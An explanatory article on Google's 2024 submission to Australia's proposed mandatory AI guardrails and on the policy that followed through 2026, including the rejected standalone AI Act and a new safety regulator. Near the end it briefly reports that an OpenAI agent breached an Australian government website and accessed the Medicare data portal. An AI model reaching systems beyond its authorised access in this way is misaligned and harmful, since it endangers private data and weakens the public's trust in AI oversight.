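# Google's 2024 submission on Australia's proposed AI guardrails

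## What did Australia propose in 2024, and what did Google send in reply?

In September 2024 the Australian government proposed ten legal duties, which it called mandatory guardrails, for organisations that build or use artificial intelligence (AI) in high-risk settings. It asked the public how to define high risk, whether these were the right duties, and whether they belonged in existing laws or in a new AI Act. Google, one of about 300 respondents, thought the definition of high risk was too broad, opposed a standalone Act and resisted a duty to disclose the sources of its training data. It also asked for a copyright exception for text and data mining, which would let developers copy works for computer analysis, including AI training, without permission.

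The government set out its ideas, without a draft bill, in a consultation document (the proposals paper), the Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Safe and responsible AI in Australia* (2024). In November 2026, Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced "mandatory" safeguards and a new AI safety regulator, according to The Straits Times' *Australia to adopt ‘mandatory’ AI safeguards* (2026).

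### From discussion paper to proposals paper

Australia already had laws that applied to AI, including privacy, consumer, copyright and anti-discrimination law, as well as sector rules for products such as medical devices. It also had voluntary AI Ethics Principles from 2019. In June 2023 the government published a discussion paper on safe and responsible AI, and respondents pointed out gaps in the existing rules. Many laws are written for decisions made by humans, so it is unclear who is responsible when an AI system makes a mistake. A person harmed by such a system may be unable to prove it without knowing how the system works. Few rules covered AI development, so regulators could not see how companies had trained their models.

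The government's interim response followed on 17 January 2024, according to AGORA's *Safe and responsible AI in Australia Consultation, Interim Response* (2024). The government found a broad consensus that voluntary commitments by companies were insufficient to prevent harm. This was its reading of its own consultation, though the next round had a similar result. It also wanted to leave low-risk uses alone, such as planning parcel deliveries or monitoring the weather. It had not settled whether the protections would come through changes to existing regulations or new AI-specific laws, according to iTnews' *Gov considers mandatory guardrails for AI*.

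A temporary AI Expert Group then advised the department on the options. Its members, who had knowledge of law, ethics, technology and First Nations values, agreed that AI differs enough from other software to warrant its own regulatory response. In the proposals paper, the department supported that view by noting that AI systems can act without human intervention, that people cannot always trace how a system reached a decision, and that the most versatile models can perform tasks their developers never intended.

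The department released the paper on Thursday 5 September 2024, according to *TCA Summary*, a briefing by the Tech Council of Australia, an industry body, but Digital Policy Alert's *Closed consultation on proposals paper for introducing mandatory guardrails for AI* gives the opening date as 4 September. The deadline of 4 October is undisputed, and also appears in *Responsible use of AI* by the lawyers Robinson and Dawson (2024). Respondents had about four weeks to answer sixteen questions: seven on the definition of high-risk AI, five on the guardrails and four on the choice of legislation.

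### The ten guardrails

The guardrails would cover AI that is high-risk because of how it is used. The government also proposed applying them to every general-purpose AI (GPAI) model, meaning one that people can use or adapt for many purposes.

The department described the ten guardrails as measures for testing, transparency and accountability. It did not group them by aim, and several serve more than one, so the grouping in the table is approximate.

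| Aim | Guardrail | What an organisation would have to do |
|---|---|---|
| Testing | 3 | Protect its AI systems, and manage the quality and origin of its data |
| Testing | 4 | Test models before release and monitor systems in use |
| Transparency | 6 | Tell people when AI affects a decision about them, when they are dealing with AI, and when AI generated what they see |
| Transparency | 8 | Share information about data, models and systems with others in the supply chain |
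| Transparency | 9 | Keep records that let outsiders check compliance |
| Accountability | 1 | Set up and publish its governance arrangements, including who is responsible for what |
| Accountability | 2 | Run a continuing process to find and reduce risks |
| Accountability | 5 | Make sure that people can understand the system, oversee it and step in |
| Accountability | 7 | Give those whom the system affects a way to complain or challenge an outcome |
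| Accountability | 10 | Assess and certify its compliance |

Several details in the proposals paper matter most to companies that train large models. Under guardrail 4, the developer of a GPAI model would have to run adversarial tests, which are deliberate attempts to bring out dangerous capabilities. Guardrail 9 would require anyone training a large, state-of-the-art GPAI model with potentially dangerous emergent capabilities to disclose the training run to the Australian Government. Guardrail 3 includes the requirement that "Data sources must be disclosed", but does not specify to whom. Google's objection to disclosure applies most directly to this requirement.

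Other proposed duties were less strict. Companies would only have to make their "best efforts" to ensure that people could detect AI-generated content, because labelling and watermarking techniques were still immature. Where no one could realistically supervise a system in real time, developers could design it so that someone could review and reverse its decisions afterwards. The department also acknowledged that record keeping can be a major burden for small and medium-sized businesses, and asked how to reduce that burden.

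Guardrail 10 would require a conformity assessment, a check that an organisation has met its obligations. The organisation would need one before putting a high-risk system on the market, then again at intervals and after any significant change. The department listed the developer, a third party, and a government entity or regulator as possible assessors, but did not choose between them. Self-assessment is much less work for a company than satisfying an outside examiner, so two respondents could both support guardrail 10 and have quite different regimes in mind.

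### Who would carry the duties, and when

The duties would fall on developers and deployers. A developer designs, builds, trains, adapts or combines AI models and applications. A deployer supplies or uses an AI system to provide a product or service. One organisation can be both, as Google is when it puts its own models into its products. End users would have no duties under the guardrails, although existing laws would still bind them.

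The department wanted to assign each task to whoever is best placed to do it, based on their access to information such as training data and their power to change the system. Who is best placed depends partly on how the model is supplied. A business that downloads an openly released model can alter it, while one that uses a model through an application programming interface (API) sends requests to a system that the developer still runs and controls. The department had not decided how much a deployer may adapt a model before the deployer counts as a developer, and it asked for views.

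The guardrails are mainly *ex ante*, or preventive: they require organisations to act before people interact with a system or are affected by it. *Ex post* rules rely on liability and remedies after harm has occurred. The department argued in the proposals paper that AI suits the preventive approach because harm can spread quickly through an economy, some of it could be catastrophic, and litigation is slow and often costly. It acknowledged that preventive rules specific to AI were relatively new in Australia, but pointed to therapeutic goods, where safety obligations already apply before a product goes on sale. The guardrails would add to, not replace, obligations under existing statutes such as the Privacy Act 1988 and the Copyright Act 1968.

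The government released a Voluntary AI Safety Standard together with the paper, and the content of the two is meant to match. The Standard is voluntary guidance for all Australian organisations that use AI, whatever the level of risk. The guardrails would be law and would apply more narrowly. For example, the department described software that fills in payroll forms from attendance records as a workplace use unlikely to be high-risk. An employer could apply the Standard to it straight away and would probably never have to apply the guardrails. The department presented the Standard as a way for businesses to start on practices that a future law would require. Chambers' *Australian Government takes the next step to legislate AI in Australia*, written by lawyers, also treats the two documents as a guide to the likely form of regulation.

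### Three ways to put the guardrails into law

The department offered three legislative routes and recommended none of them.

Under the domain-specific approach (Option 1), agencies would review the laws they administer and add any missing guardrails. Businesses and regulators already know these laws, and the government could learn along the way. A firm working in a single sector would also be less likely to face duplicate rules. But the department expected regulators to move at different speeds and adopt different definitions. Preventive duties would be possible only in fields whose laws already allow for them.

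Framework legislation (Option 2) would put the definitions, thresholds and guardrails into one new law. Its provisions would become enforceable only when Parliament or the responsible agencies amended other laws to refer to them. Existing regulators would then enforce them using the penalties they already had. The department modelled this option on the Regulatory Powers (Standard Provisions) Act 2014, which supplies standard investigation and enforcement powers for other statutes to adopt. The option would provide common definitions, but gaps between existing regimes would remain, and some of those regimes do not cover developers of AI models.

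A standalone AI Act (Option 3) would impose its own enforceable duties, including on developers, and an independent AI regulator would oversee compliance. The regulator could be a new body or an existing one with wider powers. The department took Canada's proposed Artificial Intelligence and Data Act as its closest model because that bill accounts for sectors that other laws already cover. An Australian Act could do the same by letting a sector's own law take precedence wherever it met or exceeded the new standard. The department said this option would provide the most consistent coverage and enforcement. It also said the option would add complexity and might duplicate existing duties, and that establishing a regulator would take time and money.

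All three options could produce binding rules. They differed in which statutes would contain the rules, who would enforce them and how far up the supply chain the rules would apply.

### The responses

Ed Husic, then Minister for Industry and Science, had 300 submissions by mid-October and planned to publish 256 of them on 16 October, according to Swan's *Time-Consuming and Costly* (2024) in that morning's Sydney Morning Herald. The Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Published responses* gives the total as "over 300" and adds that most respondents agreed to publication. Husic described overwhelming support for action on high-risk AI but disagreement over method. Broadly, human rights and media groups were on one side, and technology companies and banks were on the other. The Australian Financial Review's *Australian AI Act* (2024) also covered this split.

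### Google's submission as a document

The consultation closed on 4 October 2024, but it is unclear exactly when Google made its submission, how long it was or who signed it. It is also unclear whether the submission was among the 256 responses due for release on 16 October. The department has acknowledged technical problems during the consultation and invited respondents to contact it if their submissions were missing from its website.

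This account of the submission therefore relies on two press reports, not the full text. Capital Brief's *Google clashes with Australian media over AI training disclosure* quotes directly from a submission "seen by Capital Brief", a phrase that suggests the document was not yet public. The other report is Sinha (2025), *Google warns of regulatory burden, rejects standalone AI law in Australia*, published on 6 January 2025 by MLex, a news service that covers regulation. It mostly paraphrases the company.

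Capital Brief is the stronger evidence for Google's wording. Sinha's summary also mistakenly describes the guardrails as being for "personal data classified as high risk". The department proposed to classify AI systems and models by risk. The guardrails involve personal data at several points, but the Privacy Act governs it. This mistake does not undermine Sinha's report of what Google opposed, but it is a reason not to rely heavily on the exact wording of the paraphrase.

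Two other Google documents are separate from its 2024 submission and are not evidence of what it wrote about the guardrails. In August 2023, more than a year before Australia proposed the guardrails, Google asked the Australian government for copyright rules that would allow AI training, with opt-outs for those who object, according to a Guardian report relayed by Rappler. Google's *Australia AI Opportunity Agenda* is a policy document about the benefits of AI for industries such as mining, energy and agriculture.

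### Did Google oppose binding guardrails as such?

According to Sinha, Google argued that the "one-size fits all horizontal approach" proposed as part of the standalone law would not be practical, and warned of a heavier regulatory burden in an "already-stretched economy". A horizontal approach applies the same rules to every sector. This is an objection to the legal form of Option 3, and a company could hold it while accepting binding duties under sector laws.

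In the passage that Capital Brief quotes, Google wrote that "disclosure requirements are not necessary" because website publishers already have technical controls over the use of their content in training. It added that these controls let rights holders act "ex ante", the same term the department used for its preventive duties. This argument applies only to the disclosure duty, not to the other guardrails.

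In the reported sentences, Google neither accepts the ten guardrails nor says which of the remaining options it prefers. Option 1 best fits its criticism of horizontal rules. It is less clear whether Option 2 fits, because it would leave enforcement with existing regulators, as Option 1 does, but the department classed it with the standalone Act as a whole-of-economy approach. Google's complaint about uniform rules could also extend to a framework law like Option 2, in which case it would oppose two of the three options.

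## Why did Google think the definition of high-risk AI was too broad?

Google seems to have objected to classifying all general-purpose models as high-risk, but the evidence for this is thin. Sinha and Capital Brief quote the submission only on the standalone Act and training data. The link to the definition comes from *Australia*, an article by SOMO, a Dutch research group critical of large technology companies. It reports that the Digital Industry Group Inc. (DIGI), an industry body representing Google, Apple, Meta and Microsoft, among others, argued that the government should not classify all general-purpose AI as high-risk. SOMO says this approach "echoes that of" Google and three other companies, but it does not quote Google on the point or mention any alternative definition from the company.

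DIGI told SOMO that the definition "would inadvertently capture low-risk applications (such as customer service chat bots)", and denied trying to shield high-risk uses from regulation. Google may have reasoned the same way, though its membership of DIGI doesn't prove it. In its earlier *Responding to the European Commission’s AI white paper*, Google suggested improving the definition of high-risk applications, but accepted that AI in sensitive fields such as medicine and transport should meet appropriate standards.

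### Risk from use and risk from capability

The Department of Industry, Science and Resources proposed two ways for AI to qualify as high-risk. Under one, an organisation would assess the intended and foreseeable uses of its system against six principles.

| Principle | What the organisation would weigh | Example from the proposals paper |
|---|---|---|
| (a) | Unjustified harm to a person's rights under Australian human rights law or Australia's international obligations | CV-reviewing software that discriminated against women applying for engineering jobs |
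| (b) | Harm to a person's physical or mental health or safety | A pulse oximeter that overestimated blood oxygen in patients with darker skin, who then received too little treatment |
| (c) | Adverse legal effects, defamation or similarly significant effects on a person | Systems that affect access to housing or finance |
| (d) | Harm to groups, or to the collective rights of cultural groups | Systems that deepen existing inequalities, including for First Nations people |
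| (e) | Harm to the wider economy, society, environment or rule of law | Poorly designed automated environmental approvals |
| (f) | The severity and extent of the harms in (a) to (e) | The number of people affected, and the likelihood of harm |

Principle (a) is broad because it includes rights from treaties such as the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights. The department included these because Australia has no federal human rights charter and its federal human rights laws deal mostly with discrimination. Those treaties bind governments, so a company would have to work out what they mean for its software. The principle does allow justified interference with rights, for example when it is necessary for public safety.

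Principle (f) was supposed to exclude lower-risk AI, but it is a factor to consider rather than a threshold. The department required "regard" to severity without saying how severe or how likely a harm must be. It also suggested considering how effective any existing safeguards are. That could be circular, because a company with good safeguards might fall outside the guardrails and then have no duty under them to keep those safeguards.

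A model can also qualify as high-risk because of its capabilities. The department was concerned about "advanced, highly-capable GPAI models" because nobody can foresee all their applications. It argued that by the time a harm becomes foreseeable, preventive measures may come too late. The clearest fault in the draft is that its definition of a GPAI model, adapted from Canada's bill, depends only on how versatile the model is, not on how advanced it is.

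The department asked whether the guardrails should cover all GPAI models, and whether only a subset should apply to some of them. It also asked how to identify high-risk models, whether by applying the six principles, taking advice from a scientific panel or the government, or setting a threshold for the total number of arithmetic operations used in training, such as 10^25 or 10^26. The EU AI Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 operations poses systemic risk, which brings duties beyond the basic ones for all GPAI models. President Biden's 2023 executive order, since revoked, used a threshold ten times higher, 10^26, for its main reporting requirement.

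### One model, two products

Suppose a software company builds two products on the same general-purpose model. One screens CVs and rejects applicants it rates as unsuitable. The other summarises recordings of meetings. The table shows whether each product would be high-risk under four versions of the definition.

| Version of the definition | CV-screening tool | Meeting summariser |
|---|---|---|
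| Broad reading: any risk under any one principle is enough | Yes. It could discriminate (a) and cost someone a job (c) | Yes. It could attribute a damaging remark to the wrong person (c) |
| Severity threshold: the harm must be serious and reasonably likely | Yes. It affects people's livelihoods, and can repeat the same error across many applicants | No, in ordinary use |
| Fixed list of uses, like the EU's | Yes. Recruitment is on the list | No, unless an employer uses it for a listed purpose, such as evaluating staff |
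| Every GPAI model is high-risk | Yes, because of its use | Unclear. The underlying model is high-risk, but the product may not be |

The CV tool is high-risk in every row, and the Department of Industry, Science and Resources gave a very similar tool as an example of a high-risk system. The summariser is harder to classify. The department's other examples suggest that it intended something like the severity threshold. It wrote that unlocking a personal phone with facial recognition would not necessarily be high-risk, while automated rostering could be if the software ignored an employee's caring duties. Those examples are sensible, but a company reading only the principles could not be sure of reaching the same answers.

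In the last row, the summariser's status depends on whether the duties apply only to the model or also to systems built around it. The department distinguished between the two, giving GPT-4 as an example of a model and the ChatGPT app as an example of a system. If the guardrails for GPAI applied only to the model, the company that trained it would have to follow them and the summariser would stay low-risk. But the department counted anyone who adapts a model as a developer, so a firm that fine-tunes it for meetings might take on a developer's duties.

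The chatbot objection comes from the same ambiguity, which the department could have settled in a sentence or two. The duties might apply only to a general-purpose model, or also to every product built on it. The second reading would cover a huge number of ordinary tools, such as a shop's customer service chatbot, merely because they run on such a model. DIGI raised this objection, and the University of Sydney's *Response to proposed mandatory guardrails for AI in high-risk settings* shared the concern about low-risk chatbots.

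### Objections that a redraft could meet

The Australian Information Industry Association's *Submission on Proposals for Mandatory Guardrails for High-Risk AI Settings* (2024) gives the most detailed version of the industry case. Google is a member of the association, but the arguments are the association's own. The association asked whether a use becomes high-risk when it meets one principle, several or all of them. It warned that if one is enough, principles (a) and (e) could capture low-risk uses. It also complained that principle (f) has no specific measure of severity.

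The department had partly answered the first question by writing that organisations should consider the principles "as a whole", which suggests an overall judgment rather than a checklist. It is still unclear what a company should conclude when a system poses a moderate risk under one principle and none under the others.

Some organisations that don't sell AI products had similar concerns. The Reserve Bank of Australia's *Submissions Response to the Proposal Paper for Introducing Mandatory Guardrails for AI* described the principles as seeming "overly broad". The bank was also concerned that the GPAI definition could include low-risk models, such as a flower classifier. A model trained to recognise flowers is arguably adaptable for a variety of purposes, because it can be retrained to recognise other objects, but it has little in common with the advanced models that worried the department.

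The privacy regulator, the Office of the Australian Information Commissioner, broadly supported the department's approach. Swinburne University of Technology also supported a principles-based approach, but thought the draft was more a set of issues to consider than a usable definition. The Human Technology Institute, a research centre at the University of Technology Sydney, proposed changes to the principles' wording. Google's complaint about the drafting is therefore credible, whatever its interest in making it. A redraft could address the complaint by setting a minimum severity and likelihood and explaining how the principles combine.

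Submitters also disagreed about whether to add a list of uses. Per Capita's *Submission to the proposal for mandatory guardrails for AI in high-risk settings* (2024) called for a list of high-risk activities. The think tank wanted stronger regulation, including an AI Act and an AI Commissioner, so companies seeking lighter rules were not the only ones asking for a list. Swinburne suggested a list that the government could keep updating, but only to illustrate the principles, not to determine what counts as high-risk.

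The department favoured principles because it thought a list could catch low-risk uses within a high-risk field and might not keep up with new technology. The EU, which uses a list, deals with the first problem by exempting systems from the high-risk category if, for example, they only perform a narrow procedural task or prepare material for someone else's assessment. Software that sorts job applications by date might be exempt, but software that ranks the applicants would not be.

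Supporters of a principles-based definition and supporters of a list both wanted to exempt low-risk AI from the guardrails, but they disagreed over who should bear the uncertainty about what counts as high-risk. If the law sets out principles, each company has to judge its own system and may get it wrong. A list requires the government to anticipate which uses are dangerous, and people may go unprotected from a new use until the government adds it. Principles with a regularly updated list of examples seem the best compromise, provided that the law also sets a severity threshold.

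### Objections to the policy itself

The Australian Information Industry Association also proposed combining principles with a short list, but with a much higher threshold. AI would be high-risk only where there was "a clear and imminent threat of harm", with the emphasis on principle (b), health and safety. Its agreed examples were manipulation of vulnerable people, social scoring that controls access to services, predictive policing based solely on profiling, and emotion recognition used to punish workers or students. The EU AI Act bans very similar practices, so the association came close to defining high-risk AI as AI that the EU prohibits.

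The CV tool would probably not count as high-risk under this test. A biased rejection can do lasting damage to someone's career, but it is hardly an imminent threat to their health or safety. The association also wrote that the list should cover clear risks to human rights and privacy, which might include the tool, but it did not reconcile the two statements. A test of imminent harm would clarify the draft, but it would also remove many of the cases that prompted the proposal.

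The other policy dispute is whether capability alone should make an AI model high-risk. The association opposed classifying all GPAI as high-risk by default, arguing that its own approach would capture dangerous uses without a blanket category. It gave small language models in non-critical applications as an example of low-risk GPAI. According to SOMO, the Center for AI and Digital Policy, an independent research group, wanted the guardrails strengthened and applied to all GPAI models because they could help people develop weapons, carry out cyberattacks or generate child sexual abuse material. Swinburne and the consumer group CHOICE also wanted GPAI treated as high-risk, as did a Senate committee, according to TechRepublic.

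A test based only on use depends on organisations knowing what a system is for and being willing to assess it honestly. Someone who uses a general model to plan a cyberattack won't make that assessment, and the business that deploys the model usually can't inspect or remove its dangerous capabilities. The developer is in the best position to test for them before release. This is a good reason for regulating capable models directly, but not for imposing the same duties on every small, versatile model.

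Several respondents took positions between these two. The Actuaries Institute thought the proposed definition was too broad for specific GPAI rules to be feasible, but that such rules might be justified if the government narrowed it and clearly identified the risks. *Mandatory Guardrails*, a summary of another submission, argues that a single set of rules for all models and all developers would probably cause overregulation, underregulation or both. It also urges Australia to be "courageous" and use its rules to influence how companies behave worldwide. A respondent could therefore think the category too broad and still want demanding rules for the most powerful models.

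A computing threshold is one way to separate those models from the rest. The association objected to the EU's threshold of 10^25 operations, arguing that it conflates computing capacity with risk and could soon become obsolete. Both criticisms have some merit, because a model's danger also depends on its data, tools and safeguards, and better training methods let developers reach the same capability with fewer operations. But developers can estimate how many operations a model will need before training starts, which suits a preventive rule, and the threshold would exempt the small models that the association wanted to protect. A threshold would work best if it triggered closer testing and a regulator could revise it and add dangerous models that fall below it.

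Events in 2026 strengthened the case for regulating capability. The Straits Times reports that an OpenAI model breached an Australian government website, and that the planned rules include independent checks of the most advanced "frontier" models. The government proposed its new regulator after an AI agent accessed a Medicare data portal, according to iTnews' *Gov proposes AI safety regulator*. Such an intrusion doesn't fit easily on a list of uses such as recruitment or credit scoring.

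The new obligations would apply to frontier AI companies, according to Dynamic Business' *Australia could be first to criminalise AI companies that cause harm*. That is much narrower than the 2024 proposal to cover every GPAI model, and closer to the department's original concern about advanced models. The narrower scope addresses the objection about flower classifiers and small language models, but it would help Google much less because Google develops some of the most capable models itself.

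## Why did Google oppose a standalone AI Act, and did Australia pass one?

Google argued that a single AI law for the whole economy would be impractical and add to the regulatory burden on business. Australia had not passed such a law by early December 2026. The government rejected a standalone Act in December 2025 and chose to rely on existing laws. In July 2026 it promised mandatory Australian Standards for AI, which deal mostly with large data centres, and it expects to legislate the standards in early 2027. In November 2026 it also announced an AI safety regulator.

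### Google's reasons and its preferred alternative

In the passages Sinha reports, Google objected that uniform rules would not suit every industry, and that complying with another law would add costs in an "already-stretched economy". The cost objection depends on how much work the Act would add, and the passages include no estimate of this.

Neither objection shows which of the department's three options Google preferred in 2024. Its position was clearer two years later, when it told a parliamentary inquiry that existing laws already covered AI and that regulation should proceed sector by sector, according to The Queenslander's *AI giants fly in as safety, copyright debates heat up* (2026). This position is very close to Option 1, the domain-specific approach. It doesn't prove what Google wanted in 2024, but it fits what Sinha reported. Google also warned the inquiry that if Australia acted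 alone, it could become isolated from international standards, which would raise export costs for local companies and delay access to new technology.

Google supported some regulation. In *An AI Opportunity Agenda for Australia*, apparently written before the proposals paper, the company called AI "too important not to regulate" and welcomed the government's plan to aim guardrails at high-risk settings. It recommended holding responsible whichever party has the most control over preventing a harm, whether the developer, the deployer or the user. It also wanted the government to audit existing rules for gaps, overlaps and inconsistencies, and to encourage companies to build privacy and security into their products from the start.

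The agenda is harder to match to one of the three options. Google wanted "case-specific answers for the unique issues of each sector", which points to Option 1. But it also warned against siloed regulation and asked for a body of policy that agencies would coordinate, and Option 1 was the weakest on coordination. Framework legislation (Option 2) would arguably have served both aims. But the agenda responds to the government's January 2024 interim response and does not discuss the options, so it doesn't show which one Google favoured.

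### Where other submitters stood

Most of the large companies whose views the press reported agreed with Google. Atlassian and Australia's four biggest banks opposed a standalone Act, according to Swan. The Tech Council of Australia, which represents Atlassian, Canva and Telstra among others, opposed both an overarching Act and a single AI regulator. It argued that a new regulator would be slow and expensive to set up, would concentrate expertise in one place, and would discourage the government from improving digital skills in existing agencies. The Australian Financial Review reported that Amazon and National Australia Bank wanted the government to concentrate on specific high-risk uses, which could include facial recognition.

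Supporters of an Act included human rights organisations, media companies and many academic institutions. The MEAA, the union for journalists and arts workers, said only an economy-wide Act (Option 3) would deliver safe and responsible AI, and wanted it to work alongside workplace, copyright and privacy law. The Australian Academy of Science's *Submission—AI guardrails in high-risk settings* (2024) also recommended Option 3, and Per Capita wanted an AI Commissioner to enforce the new law. The consumer group CHOICE called for guardrails along the entire AI supply chain and for "whole-of-economy laws", which suggests it favoured Option 3.

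The most useful support for Google's position came from regulators, who don't sell AI. The Digital Platform Regulators Forum (DP-REG) brings together the agencies responsible for competition and consumer protection, communications and media, online safety, and privacy. In a joint submission, they gave three reasons for expecting an AI-specific Act to cause practical problems:

- AI is developing quickly and unpredictably, so a law written for one technology may not keep up.
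- A separate AI regulator might enforce duties that already exist elsewhere. For example, a transparency guardrail could duplicate the reports that the four regulators already require from digital platforms.
- Consumers might not know when, how or even whether they could complain to an AI regulator about a company's decision.

The four regulators still wanted more than the existing laws, and considered Option 2 the most suitable because it would provide common definitions while letting each regulator enforce the guardrails in its own field. They also asked for better technical skills, fewer barriers to sharing information, and a way to direct complaints to the right agency. They pointed to a British forum of digital regulators, which has its own chief executive and staff, as a model for coordination.

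A new regulator might have taken over some of the four agencies' work, so they had an interest in the answer too. Their argument about the pace of change also counts against the framework law they preferred, because its definitions can become outdated just as easily as those in an Act. Their argument about complaints is stronger. Someone refused a loan knows that the dispute is about a loan, but may not know that software made the decision. Guardrail 6, which would require companies to tell people when AI affects a decision about them, would help, as would a duty on agencies to refer complaints to one another.

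### Would an Act have duplicated existing law?

Google, the Tech Council and the regulators all raise duplication as an objection in some form. Whether the objection holds depends on what existing law requires before anyone is harmed. The department argued for the guardrails on the grounds that many Australian laws only provide remedies after harm occurs, and that few of them apply to the companies that develop AI models.

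If the CV-screening tool discriminates against women, a rejected applicant may have a claim under anti-discrimination law. But she must first suspect that the software treated her unfairly, then find evidence of how it works, which the employer may not have either. A legal duty to test the tool before using it and record the results would add to her right to sue rather than duplicate it, because it would make discrimination less likely and give her evidence if it happened anyway.

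Google's objection is correct for medical software, because therapeutic goods law is already preventive and the Therapeutic Goods Administration already oversees AI in medical device software. A standalone AI Act could require manufacturers to pass a second, similar assessment.

General-purpose models are the hardest to regulate through sector-specific rules alone. A developer may supply the same model to banks, hospitals and recruiters without belonging to any of those industries. Each sector's regulator could set rules for the companies that use the model but might have no power over the company that trained it. Amending a dozen laws to reach that developer would also create the duplication that opponents of an Act wanted to avoid.

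The objection is therefore strong in some sectors and weak in others, which is a reason to design an Act carefully rather than reject it. The department had suggested letting a sector's own law take precedence where it was strict enough. That would remove much of the overlap while still subjecting the CV tool to some preventive rules. Companies would still have to show which law applied to them, and the government would have to pay for a new regulator.

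Google's complaint about uniform rules is similarly limited, because it supports giving enforcement to existing regulators, as Option 2 would have done, more than leaving the duties out of the law. Most of the guardrails required a process, such as managing risks or keeping records, rather than a technical standard. A bank and a hospital can both follow a duty to test their systems while running completely different tests. But someone has to judge whether those tests are adequate, and a regulator that knows the industry will usually do that better.

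### From a call for an Act to a plan without one

Parliament's first response went against Google's position, with a Senate committee calling in November 2024 for new, dedicated legislation covering high-risk uses of AI across the whole economy, including a non-exhaustive list of examples, according to iTnews' *Gov should regulate 'high-risk' uses of AI, inquiry finds*. As noted earlier, the committee also wanted the law to treat general-purpose models as high-risk. Its Coalition members, McGrath and Reynolds, disagreed in *Dissenting report*. They accepted that AI policy should protect national security, intellectual property and democratic institutions, but did not want it to get in the way of the technology's opportunities.

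The Productivity Commission, the government's independent adviser on economic reform, also took a more cautious line. In an August 2025 draft report, it advised the government to pause work on the mandatory guardrails until it had finished checking existing laws for gaps. Google had recommended a similar audit in its agenda, but it had cited the commission's earlier work in support, so the similarity does not show that the commission was following Google.

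The government rejected a standalone AI Act in its National AI Plan, released on 2 December 2025. The Guardian's *Labor Rejects Standalone AI Legislation* (2025) reported that the government would rely on existing legislation instead of the Act Ed Husic had pushed for as minister. The new industry minister, Tim Ayres, presented the plan as a way to capture AI's economic benefits, share them widely and keep Australians safe. The government said it would monitor AI and respond to problems as they arose, whereas the proposals paper had taken a preventive approach.

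Google got the result it wanted on a standalone AI Act, but there is no evidence that Google caused that result. Ayres had signalled early in his tenure that an Act was not an immediate priority, and other businesses had been asking for policies that would support the use of AI.

The government repeated its position when it answered the Senate committee on 1 April 2026, more than sixteen months after the committee's report. In its response, the Australian Government (2026) said established laws, including privacy, consumer, online safety, workplace, corporations and anti-discrimination law, would remain "the foundation" for dealing with AI risks.

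The plan's main new institution was the Australian AI Safety Institute, which received A$29.8 million over four years from 2025–26 and will receive A$7.9 million a year from 2029–30. It monitors and tests frontier models, advises ministers and regulators on keeping laws up to date, and works with similar institutes abroad. The government said the institute "will not be a regulator". It can find and report dangerous flaws in models, but the 2024 proposal would have legally required developers to test their models.

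The government was relying on existing laws but also preparing to change them through a Digital Duty of Care, which would require technology companies to take steps to prevent online harms. The proposed framework expressly covers AI chatbots, according to *AI Select Committee*, an opinion article in The Point by Darcie Newland of the Working with Women Alliance. Newland criticised politicians for discussing AI and online safety separately when AI was already being used to create sexual images of real people.

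Although Google prefers sector-specific law, it has also objected to parts of this sector-specific reform. In November 2026 it told a Senate hearing that the bill's age checks could force it to block people under 18 from Gmail (Stan, 2026, *Google warns Australian safety bill could block teens from Gmail*).

### The Australian Standards for AI

On 15 July 2026 the government announced mandatory standards and set up an Office of AI. The office sits in the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet (PM&C), not in the industry department that ran the 2024 consultation. Its job is to design the standards, get them into law and "unlock AI training in Australia", according to PM&C's *Office of AI*. In *Five decisions that will define Australia’s AI future*, the law firm Corrs described the announcement as a decisive shift from voluntary guidance to mandatory regulation.

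The shift was real, but the new duties had little to do with the 2024 guardrails. According to the Albanese Government's *AI in Australia's interests* (2026), large data centres would have to underwrite their own new power supply, pay the full cost of connecting to the grid, use less power when the grid was under strain and use water as efficiently as possible. Gilbert + Tobin's *Australian Government announces mandatory AI standards for large-scale data centres* (2026) adds that operators would have to put as much power into the grid as they took out.

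The government planned to take the proposal in August to National Cabinet, where the prime minister meets state and territory leaders. *Data Center Rules Proposed for Sites Above 30MW* (Mills, 2026) mentions a National Cabinet decision that month, but this is weak evidence of what the leaders agreed. A public consultation followed in September. Mills reports that the standards would apply to data centres above 30 megawatts.

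PM&C's consultation paper, *Getting it right* (2026), has one set of requirements for large data centres and another for companies that train AI in Australia. The table compares both sets with the 2024 proposal.

| | Mandatory guardrails (2024) | Australian Standards for AI (2026 proposal) |
|---|---|---|
| Who has duties | Developers and deployers of high-risk AI | Large data centres, and companies training AI in Australia |
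| What triggers them | A risky use, or a general-purpose model | A large facility, or training in Australia |
| Main subjects | Risk management, testing, transparency, records, complaints | Energy, water, costs, communities and skills; for training, also safety, local investment and creative work |
| Employer using CV-screening software | Would have to manage risks and offer a way to complain | No comparable requirement |

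The two proposals overlap on the safety of advanced models, which the 2026 consultation also covers, according to International Business Times' *Australia Moves to Legislate Mandatory AI Infrastructure Standards* (2026). But a condition on training in Australia would not, by itself, apply to a model that Google trains in another country and sells to Australian customers. The guardrails would have applied to that model because of what it can do or how Australians use it. The standards would change very little for most businesses that only use AI.

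### New pressure for safety rules

Safety became a higher priority in September 2026, when the public learned that an OpenAI agent had breached the Medicare portal in June. By then, Parliament had set up a Joint Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence, which the opposition had proposed and the government had backed, according to *Establishment of a Joint Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence* (Hastie, Duniam and Violi, 2026).

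In its submission to this inquiry, Google recommended a sector-by-sector approach. Other AI developers were more open to new duties. The Queenslander reported that Anthropic called on governments, including Australia's, to impose safety obligations on AI companies. OpenAI said it would support mandatory reporting of incidents like its own. The Australian Chamber of Commerce and Industry accepted that the government should set standards but, like Google, wanted them to follow an international approach.

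In October the committee sent the prime minister its early advice. It wanted independent experts to work inside leading AI companies and report safety findings and incidents, according to Xinhua's *Australian inquiry calls for independent safety checks of AI companies* (2026). It also recommended that companies give security agencies early access to new models in return for permission to train them in Australia. Early access would go further than disclosing training runs under guardrail 9, because agencies could examine the model itself.

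The letter may not fully reflect the committee's independent views. Senator David Pocock said an adviser in the prime minister's office had marked up a copy before the committee sent it, and the news agency AAP saw the adviser's comments, according to The Queenslander's *‘Political’ concerns after AI inquiry’s letter vetted* (2026). The committee's two chairs, one from each major party, insisted that it was working independently.

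The committee's final report followed in late November and made more than 40 recommendations. They included a new safety regulator, according to Dynamic Business' *Parliament wants Australia to go its own way on AI*. Telecompaper's *Australian AI committee backs data centre investment and local compute* reports that the committee also supported national standards for data centres and conditions on companies that train advanced models in Australia.

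The government's own plan for a regulator, announced the same month, revives part of Option 3, which would also have created a specialist body with power over the companies that build AI. The new obligations would fall on frontier developers, so a bank or recruiter would still mainly follow existing law, as Google recommended.

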